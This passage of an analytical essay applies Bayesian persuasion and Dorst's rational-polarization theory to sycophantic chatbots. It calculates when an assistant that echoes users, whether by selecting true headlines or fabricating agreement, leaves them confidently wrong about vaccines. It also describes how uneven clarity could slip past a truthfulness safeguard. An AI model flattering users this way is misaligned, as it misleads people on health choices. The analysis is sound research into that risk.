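The judge's credence still averages 30%, since it is 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40. The investigation changes how often it reaches the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the average is the only constraint on her later credences, because any set that averages to the prior can be produced by some investigation. She still reaches 70 correct verdicts out of 100, but her mistakes are now all convictions of the innocent instead of acquittals of the guilty.

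The comparison with chatbots is right in one respect, because an assistant can make a correctly informed user cross a threshold more often without violating the martingale property. If crossing the threshold leads her to cancel a vaccination, this can harm her even though her belief stays the same on average.

The size of the prosecutor's effect is misleading, however, because the judge needs only a 50% credence to convict. With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, the bound on confident error is (0.3/0.7) × (0.5/0.5), or three in seven, which is exactly the share of innocent people the prosecutor gets convicted. At a prior of 50% and a threshold of 99%, the bound is 1 in 99. A deliberate deceiver who knew the truth could reach that bound only by confirming the claim every time it was true and one time in 99 when it was false. An impartial assistant in the vaccine example already causes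 confident error 0.77% of the time over an unlimited conversation, so with a correctly informed user, sycophancy could add at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

The prosecutor also has a single aim and designs his investigation to achieve it, while a sycophantic assistant supports whichever view the user has just voiced. The assistant should therefore be less effective than the prosecutor at producing any particular error. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who can commit to a policy in advance does at least as well as he would in any other communication game, including those where he can lie or leave things out.

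The most important difference is that the judge knows every probability in the investigation, including the three in seven, while the informed user does not know π. Chandra and colleagues describe her as having full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy, but she starts out treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She knows the form of the policy but not the number that determines how much weight to give a reply. The 1-in-99 limit then holds only on average over the rates she considers possible, so an assistant with one particular rate could exceed it. Her uncertainty about π therefore explains the errors they found for this user better than Bayesian persuasion does.

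### Rational disagreement over the same evidence

The standard theory does allow rational people's beliefs to move apart, even when they see the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

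In general, two people who agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis must move in the same direction, if they move at all. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means.

Jern and colleagues reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not, and both groups became surer of their original views. Many psychologists took this as evidence of irrationality. In Jern and colleagues' version, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but only 20% sure that most experts think it does. Bob is 20% sure that it deters crime, but 80% sure that most experts think it does. Both think that studies are usually right when the experts are right, but no better than chance when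 the experts are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect.

Under these assumptions, mixed results are evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, so the mixed results raise her credence from 80% to 88%. Bob's falls from 20% to 12% for the same reason.

Neither of them could have expected this beforehand. Before reading the studies, Alice gives a 40% probability to mixed results, 30% to two favorable studies, which would raise her credence to 96%, and 30% to two unfavorable ones, which would lower it to 54%. The weighted average of her possible later credences is still 80%. Two favorable studies would also have raised Bob's credence, to 46%, and brought him and Alice closer together.

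This explains how one pair of people can diverge, but not why whole groups do. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, point out that if people's background beliefs were unrelated to their opinions, as many pairs would converge as diverge. They discuss an experiment on nuclear deterrence by Plous, in which people read about a false alarm that officials caught within three minutes. This can be good news to someone who thinks safeguards matter most and bad news to someone who thinks the system should not fail in the first place. Most participants already knew about the incident. Benoît and Dubra argue that earlier incidents like it would have reassured people who care about safeguards, so these people would have entered the experiment as supporters of deterrence. More evidence of the same kind then pushes supporters and opponents further apart, although in their model everyone's beliefs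 eventually converge.

These explanations show that divergence can be rational, not that it was rational in any particular experiment. Jern and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own reconstruction, since nobody recorded what the participants assumed about experts. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated another of Jern and colleagues' experiments in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. The participants, 314 American adults, diagnosed a fictional patient from two conflicting test results. In the condition where an ideal Bayesian would become surer of the initial diagnosis, 44.8% of participants did so, compared with 30.5% in a control condition. But the average change in certainty did not differ significantly from the control, so people diverged less than an ideal Bayesian would have.

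An agreeable assistant instead pushes people apart by giving them different evidence. In the vaccine example, two users who see the same reply and differ only in how sycophantic they think the assistant is would not move in opposite directions. An alarming reply multiplies the odds that vaccines are dangerous by at least 1 for every assistant in the table, so the more suspicious user is less worried by it.

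### Whether anyone has the right picture

The main objection to this view is that no real user is correctly informed about her assistant. She would need to know how often it flatters, whether it invents things, how many facts it had to choose from and which view it thought she held. She would also need to know how much weight each fact deserves. A theorem about someone who knows all this may have little bearing on people who don't, even if they reason perfectly from what they do know.

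A user who knows only roughly how sycophantic the assistant is may still be moved in a predictable direction. As an order-of-magnitude estimate, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π between 50% and 70% for a range of leading models. Suppose a user talks to a fabricating sycophant with π = 0.7 but takes π to be 0.5 and never revises that figure. Vaccines are safe, but she is already nearly sure that they are dangerous and says so every time. Of a hundred replies, about 82 will be alarming and 18 reassuring. If she weights them as though π were 0.5, they multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by about 38. The correct weights would cut those odds to less than a quarter of what they were.

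The error also may not shrink as the conversation goes on. If the assistant always fabricates but she still takes π to be 0.5, every reply agrees with her and she gives each one a weight of 1.14. She reaches 99% confidence only when replies supporting one side outnumber those supporting the other by 35, compared with 12 for the naive user. But nothing she hears depends on the truth, so a user who starts at 50% is still as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

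A defender of the standard view can answer that an ideal reasoner would spread her credence over all possible values of the rate π, instead of settling on one, and revise it as the replies came in. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations does this, so she has to learn about both the assistant and vaccines from the same replies.

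## The view that ambiguous evidence makes predictable drift rational

Even a user who is unsure how often her assistant flatters her is assumed to know how much each headline should change her beliefs if it came from an impartial source. Dorst drops this assumption because he thinks people's evidence is often ambiguous, and he argues that the predictable drift in beliefs this allows can be rational.

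### Doubt about one's own rationality

Dorst's *Why Rational People Polarize* describes someone who tosses a fair coin, looks at it, and says with a slight grin that you might want to think about heads. The remark could be a hint, a trick, or a double bluff. A listener might reasonably end up a little over 50% confident that it landed heads, but she should not be sure that this is the right response. If the speaker had said "It landed heads", the listener would have had no such doubt.

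Evidence can be weak without being ambiguous. A single headline in the vaccine example is weak, but the user knows exactly how weak. But Dorst holds that very ambiguous evidence must also be weak, because someone who is quite unsure how to react to a remark should not change her mind much in response to it.

Standard Bayesian models rule out this kind of doubt. In these models, a person learns by getting the answer to a question, such as whether the next headline is alarming, and she can always tell which answer she got. She can then work out from her prior what her credence should be. Dorst calls this assumption "No Ambiguity," meaning that whatever credence is rational for her, she is rationally certain that it is the rational one.

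He rejects it partly because people's opinions do seem to drift in ways they could foresee. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He had no view on whether philosophers can separate statements true by definition from statements true because of the facts. Most students at Oxford thought so and most at Harvard did not, so he could tell how each choice would affect his opinion, although the choice was no evidence either way.

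Dorst also has a more careful argument, in which a man named Nathan is about to become interested in politics. Nathan is 50% sure that abortion is wrong and 50% sure that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he is 50% sure that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that almost everyone who takes up politics accepts both or rejects both. If he is 80% sure that he will end up at least 70% confident in one of these packages, his expected credence in "both or neither" is at least 56%. He can therefore expect to become more confident in "both or neither", which supporters of both parties believe, even though he can't tell which party he will join.

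Dorst has a more general proof that allows Nathan to see a connection between the two issues from the start. One could argue that he should, since if Republicans are right about abortion they may be right about guns too. The proof assumes only that Nathan expects his later opinions on the two issues to go together, and that he doesn't expect to come to see the claims as more opposed than he does now. This argument is fairly good evidence that real people violate the martingale property. Dorst needs some other standard of rationality to argue that they can do so rationally.

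### What the value of evidence requires

His standard is the value of evidence, an idea he traces to David Blackwell and I. J. Good. An update meets this standard if the person expects beforehand that, whatever options she might face, choosing by her later credences will turn out at least as well as choosing now. Dorst and colleagues showed in earlier work that this is equivalent to expecting her later estimates to be at least as accurate as her present ones. It is also equivalent to being safe from a "Dutch book", a set of bets offered before and after the update that together guarantee her a loss.

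This standard does not imply the martingale property, though people commonly assume it does. Dorst gives a simple counterexample. A person is 50% confident that she is in a good situation rather than a bad one. If the situation is good, her evidence will make it rational to be certain that it is. If it is bad, it will be rational for her to stay at 50%. Her later credence is more accurate than her prior in the good situation and equally accurate in the bad one, so she loses nothing by following it. Yet her later credence that the situation is good will be 75% on average.

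A standard Bayesian would say that she has made a mistake in the bad situation. If good situations always make her certain, her uncertainty shows that she is in a bad one, so her credence should fall to zero. Dorst replies that she can infer this only if she can tell that she has learned nothing, and in his example she has learned nothing without knowing it.

### A search for a hidden word

Dorst makes this less strange by adding a fair coin toss to his word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to find an English word that fits a string. There is such a word if the coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. She knows these rules, so she starts out 50% sure that there is a word. Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one.

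| Outcome | Probability | Standard Bayesian credence in a word | Rational credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

On the standard account, when her search fails, she learns only that it failed. Searches fail in three quarters of cases, and a third of those cases contain a word, so her credence that there is a word should be 1/3.

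Dorst thinks she has more to go on, because some strings look like words. With \_E\_RT, she may have a sense that something fits before "heart" comes to mind. In his model a string is word-like exactly when there is a word, so when she has missed one she should raise her credence to 2/3. But she can't tell for certain whether the string is word-like. She therefore doesn't know whether her rational credence is 1/3 or 2/3, which makes her evidence ambiguous. Her average rational credence is

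1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/12

or about 58%. When there is a word, her credence rises by 33 percentage points on average, and when there is none it falls by 17. It always moves towards the truth, but it moves further when there is a word.

These credences also lead to better decisions. Suppose Haley can buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if there is a word. Before the search, the ticket's expected value is also 50 cents. With the standard credences, she buys it only when she has found a word, and she gains 12.5 cents on average. With Dorst's, she also buys it when there is a word she has missed, which raises her average gain to 25 cents. She never buys a losing ticket, because her credence is only 1/3 when there is no word.

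The same is true of any other decision. The standard credences come from Bayes' rule, and a Bayesian never expects free evidence to make her decisions worse. Dorst's credences differ from the standard ones only when there is a word and she has missed it. If her higher credence that there is a word makes her switch options, the new option must be better than the old one if there is a word. Since there is one, the switch cannot hurt her.

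However, as Dorst acknowledges, Haley does not reach her credence of 2/3 by applying Bayes' rule to anything she has learned. If a perfectly rational person must at least update by Bayes' rule, Haley is not perfectly rational. The person in the good-or-bad example meets this requirement, because each of her later credences follows by Bayes' rule from what she learned, but she does not know what she learned.

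### How much drift the theorems allow

Dorst proves that, without ambiguity, an update meets the value-of-evidence standard if and only if it has the martingale property. This is because a person who always knows her rational credence can act on it. Suppose she now thinks the claim is true only half the time in the cases where her later credence will be 2/3. Her later self would recognize those cases and accept bets that she now considers bad, so she would not want her later self to decide. She avoids this problem only if each possible later credence matches the probability she now gives the claim in the cases where she would have that credence. The average of her possible later credences then equals her prior. In Haley's case, there is a word every time her rational credence is 2/3, but she can't make money from this because she can't recognize those cases.

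Dorst also proves a converse. If an update meets the standard for some prior and may leave the person with ambiguous evidence, then for infinitely many priors it both meets the standard and violates the martingale property. He sums up the two results by calling ambiguity "necessary and sufficient" for predictable polarization to be rational. "Sufficient" here means only that there will be drift on some claim for some priors, not that a particular person will drift on a particular question. For word searches, he proves more specifically that under fairly mild conditions the expected drift is towards there being a word.

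These theorems concern the average credence. Dorst calls a shift in the average "expectable" and reserves "predictable" for cases where a person can be confident of a large shift. The value of evidence rules out predictable shifts. If Haley were 90% sure that she would end up 90% confident of a claim, she would already have to be at least 81% confident of it.

The standard also limits how often she can become confident in a falsehood. It implies that, among the cases where her credence ends up at 99% or more, she must now expect the claim to be true at least 99% of the time. If she starts at 50%, the cases where she ends up that sure and the claim is true can make up at most half of all cases. The cases where she ends up that sure and the claim is false can make up at most 1/99 of that half. So if the claim is false, the chance that she ends up at least 99% sure of it is at most 1 in 99.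 The standard theory gives the same limit, so ambiguity alone lets her drift without raising the limit on confident error.

Dorst has to weaken the standard to get large shifts. He imagines Haley doing a long series of word searches, each with its own coin, and asks how confident she will become that more than half the coins landed heads. After each search she forgets the letters but keeps the credence she ended with. Dorst now requires each step to improve her accuracy only on the questions she cares about: how the searches went and how the coins landed. Every step passes this test, but the whole series can take her from about 50% to near certainty, and she can foresee this from the start.

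In a typical run of 100 searches, she finds 25 words, misses 25, and sees 50 strings that contain no word. Her credences imply about 58 heads, and she is about 97% sure that more than half the coins landed heads, although the true number is 50. In a long series, she will almost always become nearly certain that more than half landed heads, whether or not it is true. The weaker standard therefore does not protect her from confident error.

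Dorst expects some readers to reject the argument at this point. He also conjectures that the drift would be impossible if each step had to improve her accuracy about which credences are rational, as well as about the coins. He defends the weaker standard by arguing that everyone forgets most of the details behind their opinions, and that it seems too harsh to call this irrational. This is a reasonable view of ordinary people, but it departs somewhat from the idea of a perfect reasoner.

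### The word-search experiment

Dorst recruited 250 English speakers online to test the mechanism and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant received evidence about four coin tosses. One group did word searches. In the heads version, a word fitted only if the coin had landed heads, and in the tails version, only if it had landed tails.

The other group saw marbles drawn from urns. In their heads version, the urn held one black marble and one of another color if the coin landed heads, and no black marbles if it landed tails. Drawing a marble that isn't black is weak evidence of tails, but its strength is clear. It should lower credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. The urns tested whether people drift simply because they react too little to weak evidence.

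| Evidence | Average credence in heads, heads version | Average credence in heads, tails version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word searches | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urns | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

Everyone had started at about 50%. The gap was significantly larger for word searches than for urns, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 23 points for the difference between the gaps. One of Dorst's six main predictions failed, because credences in the heads version were not significantly higher for word searches than for urns. Almost all the movement came from strings that had a completion, and people stayed close to 50% when there was none.

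The experiment is good evidence that searches like this cause drift, but much weaker evidence for Dorst's explanation. His model implies that people who miss a word should be more confident than people who face a string with no word. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42% and 39%, respectively, which is not a significant difference. The difference was significant, 52% against 45%, when he counted people as having found a word only if they were 100% confident, but he had not planned that analysis.

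Participants may also have misjudged their own skill. The urn group knew the chances, but nobody told the word-search group how often people find a word in seven seconds. Someone who thinks she rarely finds words will lower her credence only slightly when she fails. If she actually finds them fairly often, her credence will rise on average. Like the naive user, she would have a misspecified model, but her mistake would be about her own abilities.

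The results also don't show that the participants gained from their searches. Dorst reports that the squared error of the groups' average credences fell from 0.25 to 0.17. But individual answers varied a lot around those averages, and the published means and standard deviations imply that their average squared error was about 0.25, no better than staying at 50%. Dorst suggests that people's credences are noisy versions of the rational ones, which could explain the result. Still, his standard requires an update to improve accuracy if it changes anything, and the participants' updates did not when measured by the squared error of individual answers.

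### Encouragement after a job interview

Dorst's *Polarization Rational In Politics* applies the idea to a nervous job candidate who asks a friend for reassurance. The friend reminds her how excited the interviewers were. When she worries that one of them looked unhappy, the friend says that he is always grumpy, so it probably had nothing to do with her. She knew the friend would encourage her, so the encouragement is no evidence that she got the job. But she feels more confident afterwards, and she could have expected to. According to Dorst, this happens because the friend makes the good signs clear and the bad signs ambiguous, which weakens the bad signs.

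*Rational Polarization* includes a model of arguments that fits this case. Suppose the candidate is 50% sure that she got the job, and her friend's argument is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, the chance that she got the job is 60%, and if it is bad, 40%. Good arguments are easier to recognize than bad ones, so her credence that the argument is good rises from 50% to 90% when it is good, but falls only to 40% when it is bad. Her credence that she got the job is then 58% after a good argument and 48% after a bad one, an average of 53%.

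Dorst simulated 100 people who each heard 100 random arguments for a claim, and another 100 who heard arguments against it. The groups' average credences in the claim ended at 65% and 33%, a noticeable split but far from certainty. The split depends on people listening passively. If they looked for flaws in the arguments and always found those that existed, there would be no ambiguity and no drift. If they found only some of the flaws, the drift could shrink or reverse.

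An agreeable assistant could do what the friend does without saying anything false. If a user says she is worried about the flu shot, the assistant could describe the child's allergic reaction plainly, then mention the study that found no link with autism and add several vague doubts about its methods. Unlike the factual sycophant, it would have told her about both headlines. A safeguard against false claims or omitted facts would therefore miss the problem, but one that required equal clarity on both sides might catch it.

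The assistant could also help her find flaws in studies she dislikes. In another of Dorst's simulations, people chose which studies to examine by how much accuracy they expected to gain. One group was better at finding flaws in studies on one side, and the other group in studies on the other side. Both groups started at 50% confidence and ended at averages of about 60% and 39%. The philosopher Thomas Kelly had argued that such selective scrutiny can rationally polarize people only if they are unaware of being selective. Dorst thinks that with ambiguous evidence it can do so even if they know. If he is right, knowing that an assistant is agreeable would not be enough to stop a rational user from drifting.

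Unlike the friend, the assistant has no fixed side, so an undecided user cannot predict which way her opinion will shift. But she can expect to become more confident in whichever view she voices first.

No published model seems to put a sycophantic assistant into Dorst's framework. Chandra and colleagues cite him only as one of many researchers who have explained polarization as rational, and the user in their model knows how probable each headline is if vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user in Batista and Griffiths's model is wrong about where her examples come from, but she isn't unsure what they mean. A model in Dorst's framework would have to specify how clearly the assistant presents each side and show that the user's credences meet the value-of-evidence standard, because otherwise the drift might simply be a mistake.

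Such a model would probably explain mild drift better than it would explain delusion, because the full standard keeps confident error rare. To explain how someone like Allan Brooks became convinced of a false discovery over 300 hours of conversation, it would have to use the weaker standard and assume that he forgot most of the details. That assumption is plausible for such a long conversation, but nobody has tested it.

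### Whether the drift is really rational

The post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view. It argues that the ambiguity disappears once Haley has a complete set of prior credences, covering both whether there is a word and everything she might observe. She does not need to trust any single model of how word searches work, because her prior can average over all the models she thinks possible. If the look of a string matters, she can treat the impression it makes on her as another observation and update on it by Bayes' rule.

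Suppose that in 2/3 of the cases where Haley has missed a word, she has a feeling that one fits, and that she has the same feeling in 1/3 of the cases where there is no word. If she has found nothing, her credence should be 1/2 when she has the feeling and 1/5 when she doesn't. Her average credence, including the cases where she finds a word, is then exactly 1/2, so there is no drift.

Dorst already replies in the paper that this objection assumes Haley can always tell whether she had the feeling. He thinks people can respond to evidence without being sure that they have, just as a person can be humble without knowing it. His model depends on this, because if Haley noticed that her credence was 2/3 and was certain that this was the rational credence, she could infer that there was a word. Dorst therefore allows her to know her credence, but not that it is the rational one.

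The two sides disagree more about what "rational" means than about people. The post accepts that people cannot keep consistent credences about everything they might observe and may drift as a result, but it treats the drift as a sign of imperfect reasoning. If "perfectly rational" means having unlimited computing power and always knowing what one has observed, the post is right that a perfectly rational user will not drift predictably. Dorst's argument is about users who do not always know what they have observed, which includes everyone who talks to a chatbot.

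A commenter on the post tries to show that Haley would lose money. With the numbers from the word search, a trader first pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. He then offers 42 cents for a promise to give him a matching ticket on tails after the search, because she expects her later credence in tails to average 5/12. If she accepts, he has paid 92 cents for a guaranteed dollar. But Haley has no reason to accept the second offer. She now thinks tails is 50% likely, so the ticket is worth 50 cents to her, whatever she expects her later credence to be.

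Still, the comment does point to something odd. Suppose the trader buys the heads ticket now and agrees to buy the tails ticket after the search, at whatever price Haley then considers fair. He will pay more than a dollar in total when there is no word to find, but only 92 cents on average. Dorst's guarantee covers choices between options fixed in advance, and here the price depends on Haley's later credence. So she should refuse to promise to trade at prices set by her later credences, even though she is willing to base her other decisions on them.

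She may also be able to do better than follow Dorst's credences. She knows beforehand that after a failed search her credence will average 4/9, although there is a word in only 1/3 of those cases. She could correct for this drift by subtracting 1/9 whenever she finds nothing, which would leave her at 5/9 when she has missed a word and 2/9 when there is none. Her average credence over all cases would then be exactly 1/2, and her average squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, would fall from 0.083 to 0.074. The correction would still make some decisions worse. If a ticket cost 60 cents, for example, she would no longer buy it when she had missed a word.

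Dorst says that once the search is over, Haley should expect any such correction to make her less accurate, since she can't tell which of her credences are too high. He assumes in a footnote that she has no better update available, which is a substantial assumption about someone who can predict her own drift. His results show that a drifting reasoner can still expect to gain from her evidence, but not that drifting is the best she can do.

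### Other meanings of "ambiguity"

Economists have also linked ambiguity to polarization, but they mean different things by the word. In a 2013 paper by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, it means unknown odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn that they know holds equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. In the paper's model, people who dislike unknown odds make cautious predictions. Unlike standard Bayesians, two such people can move their predictions in opposite directions after the same signal, even if they agree on how likely it was under each hypothesis. They need not doubt their own rationality, and Dorst points out that their updates can violate the value of evidence.

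Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) use "ambiguous" for signals that are open to interpretation. In their model, a person reads an unclear signal as support for what she already believes, then remembers it as if it had been clear. TBPN Digest (2025) gives the example of someone who sees three signals for her view, three against it and three unclear ones, and counts them as six to three in her favor. If each signal shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, as in the vaccine example, a person who started at 60% should stay there but ends up at 84%. Someone who started at 40% ends up at 16% after the same nine signals.

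Dorst counts this model among those that violate the value of evidence, because the person loses information about the question on which she polarizes. Haley forgets the letters, but her credences about the coins don't change. A chatbot user could easily make the mistake that Fryer, Harms and Jackson describe. If an assistant tells her that her theory is interesting but unproven, and a week later she remembers only that the assistant agreed with her, her credence in the theory will be too high, and Dorst's theorems would not show that it is rational.

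## Which features of the feedback cause the drift

Unlike Dorst's word searcher, the naive user knows how much weight to give an impartially chosen headline, but an onlooker who knows how her assistant works can still predict where its replies will push her. We can calculate how far one reply moves her on average, then change one feature of the conversation at a time to see which features cause the drift. Chandra and colleagues used simulations, but this calculation needs only their published parameters.

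### The average step

Suppose again that vaccines are safe, and let p be the user's credence that they are. A reassuring headline multiplies her odds that they are safe by 1.5, which counts as a step of +1, and an alarming one divides those odds by 1.5, which counts as a step of −1.

With an impartial assistant, 60% of her headlines are reassuring whatever she thinks, so her average step is 0.2. A full-time fabricating sycophant supports the view she voices, which is the true one with probability p, so her average step is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

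A full-time factual sycophant with two headlines to choose from gives her a reassuring one 84% of the time when she has said that vaccines are safe, for an average step of 0.68. When she has voiced doubts, it does so only 36% of the time, for an average step of −0.28. Weighted by how often she voices each view, this comes to 0.68p − 0.28(1 − p), or 0.96p − 0.28. Adding the impartial replies gives her average step at any sycophancy rate π:

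factual sycophant: π(0.96p − 0.28) + 0.2(1 − π)

fabricating sycophant: π(2p − 1) + 0.2(1 − π)

The factual formula simplifies to 0.2 + 0.48π(2p − 1). The 0.2 is what she would learn from an impartial assistant, and the rest is an echo of her own opinion. The 0.48 is the chance that the day's two headlines point in different directions, which is the only case where the assistant has a choice. At p = 50% the echo is zero, so an undecided user moves towards the truth as fast, on average, as she would with an impartial assistant. The factual sycophant harms her only when she leans the wrong way. The fabricating sycophant echoes her more strongly and also reduces the 0.2.

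### The tipping point

With a full-time factual sycophant, the average step is zero when p, the user's confidence in the truth, is 0.28/0.96, or about 29%. Above this threshold she moves towards the truth on average, and below it she moves away. In both cases, the average step grows as she gets further from the threshold. With a full-time fabricating sycophant, the threshold is 50%.

This explains why the factual sycophant misleads about one user in seven and the fabricating one misleads half. Users in the simulations start at 50%, well above 29%. With the factual sycophant, a user has to see three more alarming headlines than reassuring ones before her belief drifts, on average, away from the truth. With the fabricating one, a single alarming reply is enough.

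She can still cross the tipping point in either direction by chance. Someone who starts 23% sure of the truth has about a 44% chance of ending up certain of it with a full-time factual sycophant. But once she is 99% sure of the falsehood, she has only about a 1 in 200 chance of ever coming back.

### Temporary and permanent error

A user who is already nearly certain of the falsehood may stay wrong forever if her average step is negative. If it is positive, occasional contrary replies eventually bring her back. Setting p to zero in the formulas gives an average step of 0.2 − 0.48π for the factual sycophant and 0.2 − 1.2π for the fabricating one, so permanent error is possible only when π is above 5/12 (about 42%) for the factual sycophant and above 1/6 (about 17%) for the fabricating one.

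Below these rates, every naive user eventually reaches the truth, unless she started completely certain of the falsehood. But she may first become confident in the falsehood, and recovering may take a long time. With a factual sycophant at π = 0.4, just under the threshold, about 4.7% of users who start at 50% become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, compared with 0.8% with an impartial assistant. These users then take more than 1,100 rounds on average to return to 50%, compared with 60 with an impartial assistant. An error that lasts a thousand rounds may be as bad as a permanent one if, for example, the user cancels a vaccination in the meantime.

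Because the simulations stopped after 100 rounds, they could not distinguish temporary error from lasting error. The increase in confident error that Chandra and colleagues found at π = 0.1 is entirely temporary. They roughly estimate that π is between 0.5 and 0.7 for real models, which is above both thresholds.

### Many facts to choose from

Chandra and colleagues gave the assistant two headlines a day "for convenience of simulation". The number matters a great deal. If the assistant has k headlines to choose from and the user has voiced doubts, it must reassure her only when all k are reassuring, which has a probability of 0.6^k. Her average step is then 2 × 0.6^k − 1 when the assistant is being sycophantic and 0.2 when it isn't. The combined step is negative when

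π > 0.2 / (1.2 − 2 × 0.6^k)

| Headlines to choose from | Rate above which error can be permanent | Tipping point at π = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3 | 26% | 39% |
| 5 | 19% | 46% |
| 10 | 16.8% | 49.7% |
| Any number, with fabrication | 16.7% | 50% |

A truthful assistant cannot flatter the user when it has only one headline to report. When it can choose from ten, it does almost exactly as much harm as an assistant that makes things up. The simulations therefore make truthfulness look more protective than it would be on most real questions, where there are many more true reports to choose from. For example, thousands of true reports could worry a parent about vaccines.

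The formula assumes that new headlines arrive in every round. On a question with a fixed stock of facts, a truthful assistant would eventually run out of agreeable ones, while a fabricating assistant could keep inventing them. The truthful assistant would then have to repeat itself, and a careful user would not count the same fact twice.

### Weak facts

The thresholds also depend on how likely each headline is to point to the truth. If that probability is s instead of 0.6, a factual sycophant with k headlines can cause permanent error when π is above (2s − 1)/(2s − 2s^k). For a fabricating sycophant, the threshold is (2s − 1)/(2s).

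| Chance that a headline points to the truth | Threshold, factual with two headlines | Threshold, factual with ten | Threshold, fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| 60% | 42% | 17% | 17% |
| 70% | 95% | 30% | 29% |
| 80% | None | 43% | 38% |

If more than about 71% of headlines point to the truth, a factual sycophant with only two headlines to choose from cannot cause permanent error, even if it always flatters, because both headlines will favor the truth more than half the time. Reliable news protects users less against a sycophant that fabricates, which never needs to flatter in more than half of its replies to make permanent error possible. People are most exposed on topics where there is a lot of evidence but each piece is weak.

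Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion about a bias in how the reader interprets evidence. Their reader starts at 50% and receives honest signals, but she sometimes misreads a signal against the view she currently favors as support for it. She doesn't know that she does this, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. She can become permanently sure of a falsehood if the bias is strong enough or the signals are weak enough.

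With the numbers from the vaccine example, a reader who leans towards the falsehood and misreads a share q of the reassuring headlines has an average step of 0.2 − 1.2q. The same formula, with π in place of q, gives the average step of a nearly certain user of the fabricating sycophant. An assistant that invents agreement in one reply out of six therefore has the same effect on that user as misreading one reassuring headline in six has on the reader.

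Rabin and Schrag also found that a reader who has recently changed her mind is likely to be less confident than she should be, because she had been misreading evidence that supported her new view. Similarly, if a naive user of a factual sycophant comes to believe the truth while the assistant is still supporting her doubts, she has better evidence than she realizes, because the assistant reassured her only when it had nothing alarming to offer.

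### A slant that ignores the user

An assistant can also choose facts to suit its own agenda. Suppose that in a share π of its replies, it picks an alarming headline whenever one is available, whatever the user has said. With two headlines to choose from, the user's average step is 0.2 − 0.48π at every credence. All naive users therefore reach the truth if π is below 5/12 and become certain that vaccines are dangerous if it is above.

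The propagandist, whose slant is fixed, has the same threshold as the factual sycophant. At full strength, the propagandist misleads everybody, while the factual sycophant misleads about one in seven of those who start at 50%. The propagandist causes much more error, but it moves all users the same way, so it does not spread them apart. Only an assistant that responds to what each user says can split people with the same starting beliefs and the same news into two opposed camps.

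Statisticians have long understood the effect of a fixed slant. In 1966 Robert Berk showed that when none of a Bayesian's hypotheses describes the process behind her data, she becomes certain of whichever one comes closest to it. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the real process than under the hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths use an equivalent measure in their result for impartial examples.

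An assistant that is always slanted gives alarming headlines 64% of the time. The naive user expects 60% if vaccines are dangerous and 40% if they are safe. The divergence between the actual and expected rates is 0.003 for "dangerous" and 0.117 for "safe", so she ends up certain that vaccines are dangerous. The difference between the two divergences is 0.28 times the logarithm of 1.5, which is again her average step.

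These figures also suggest why the false picture can survive. A user who is sure that vaccines are dangerous expects 60% of the headlines to be alarming and hears 64%, a small discrepancy. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) shows that a wrong model can persist even when people can switch to the correct one and see an infinite amount of data. It applies this result to people who follow the news without fully recognizing its reporting bias, and finds that a simplistic two-sided view of politics is more robust among them than the more complex correct view.

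### When beliefs shape the evidence

Berk's result covers evidence that arrives in the same way whatever the reasoner believes. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies a decision maker whose beliefs affect what she sees. She has two models of the world, both of which may be wrong. In each period she draws one at random, with probability equal to her credence in it, and acts as if it were true. The naive user does the same when she voices a view. Her average step is a mixture of the steps that follow each action, weighted by her credences, as in the formulas above.

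Dai and colleagues prove that, when the two models recommend different actions, the long-run outcome depends on the sign of the average step after each action:

- If each action produces evidence for the model that recommends it, the decision maker becomes certain of one model or the other. Early luck helps to decide which.
- If both actions produce evidence for the same model, she becomes certain of that model from any starting point short of certainty.
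- If each action produces evidence against the model that recommends it, she never settles on either.

One example is a firm that chooses between a high and a low price while it learns about demand. If sales at each price fit the theory of demand that justifies that price, the firm ends up charging one price forever, possibly the wrong one.

In the vaccine example, voicing the true view always brings more support for it. When users voice doubts, the replies still favor the truth on average if the sycophancy rate π is below 5/12 for the factual sycophant or 1/6 for the fabricating one, so users converge on the truth. Above these rates, the replies favor the doubts on average, and users split. Dai and colleagues prove their results for a model with normally distributed rewards, but they note that the classification depends only on which view the replies favor on average in each case, along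 with some mild technical conditions.

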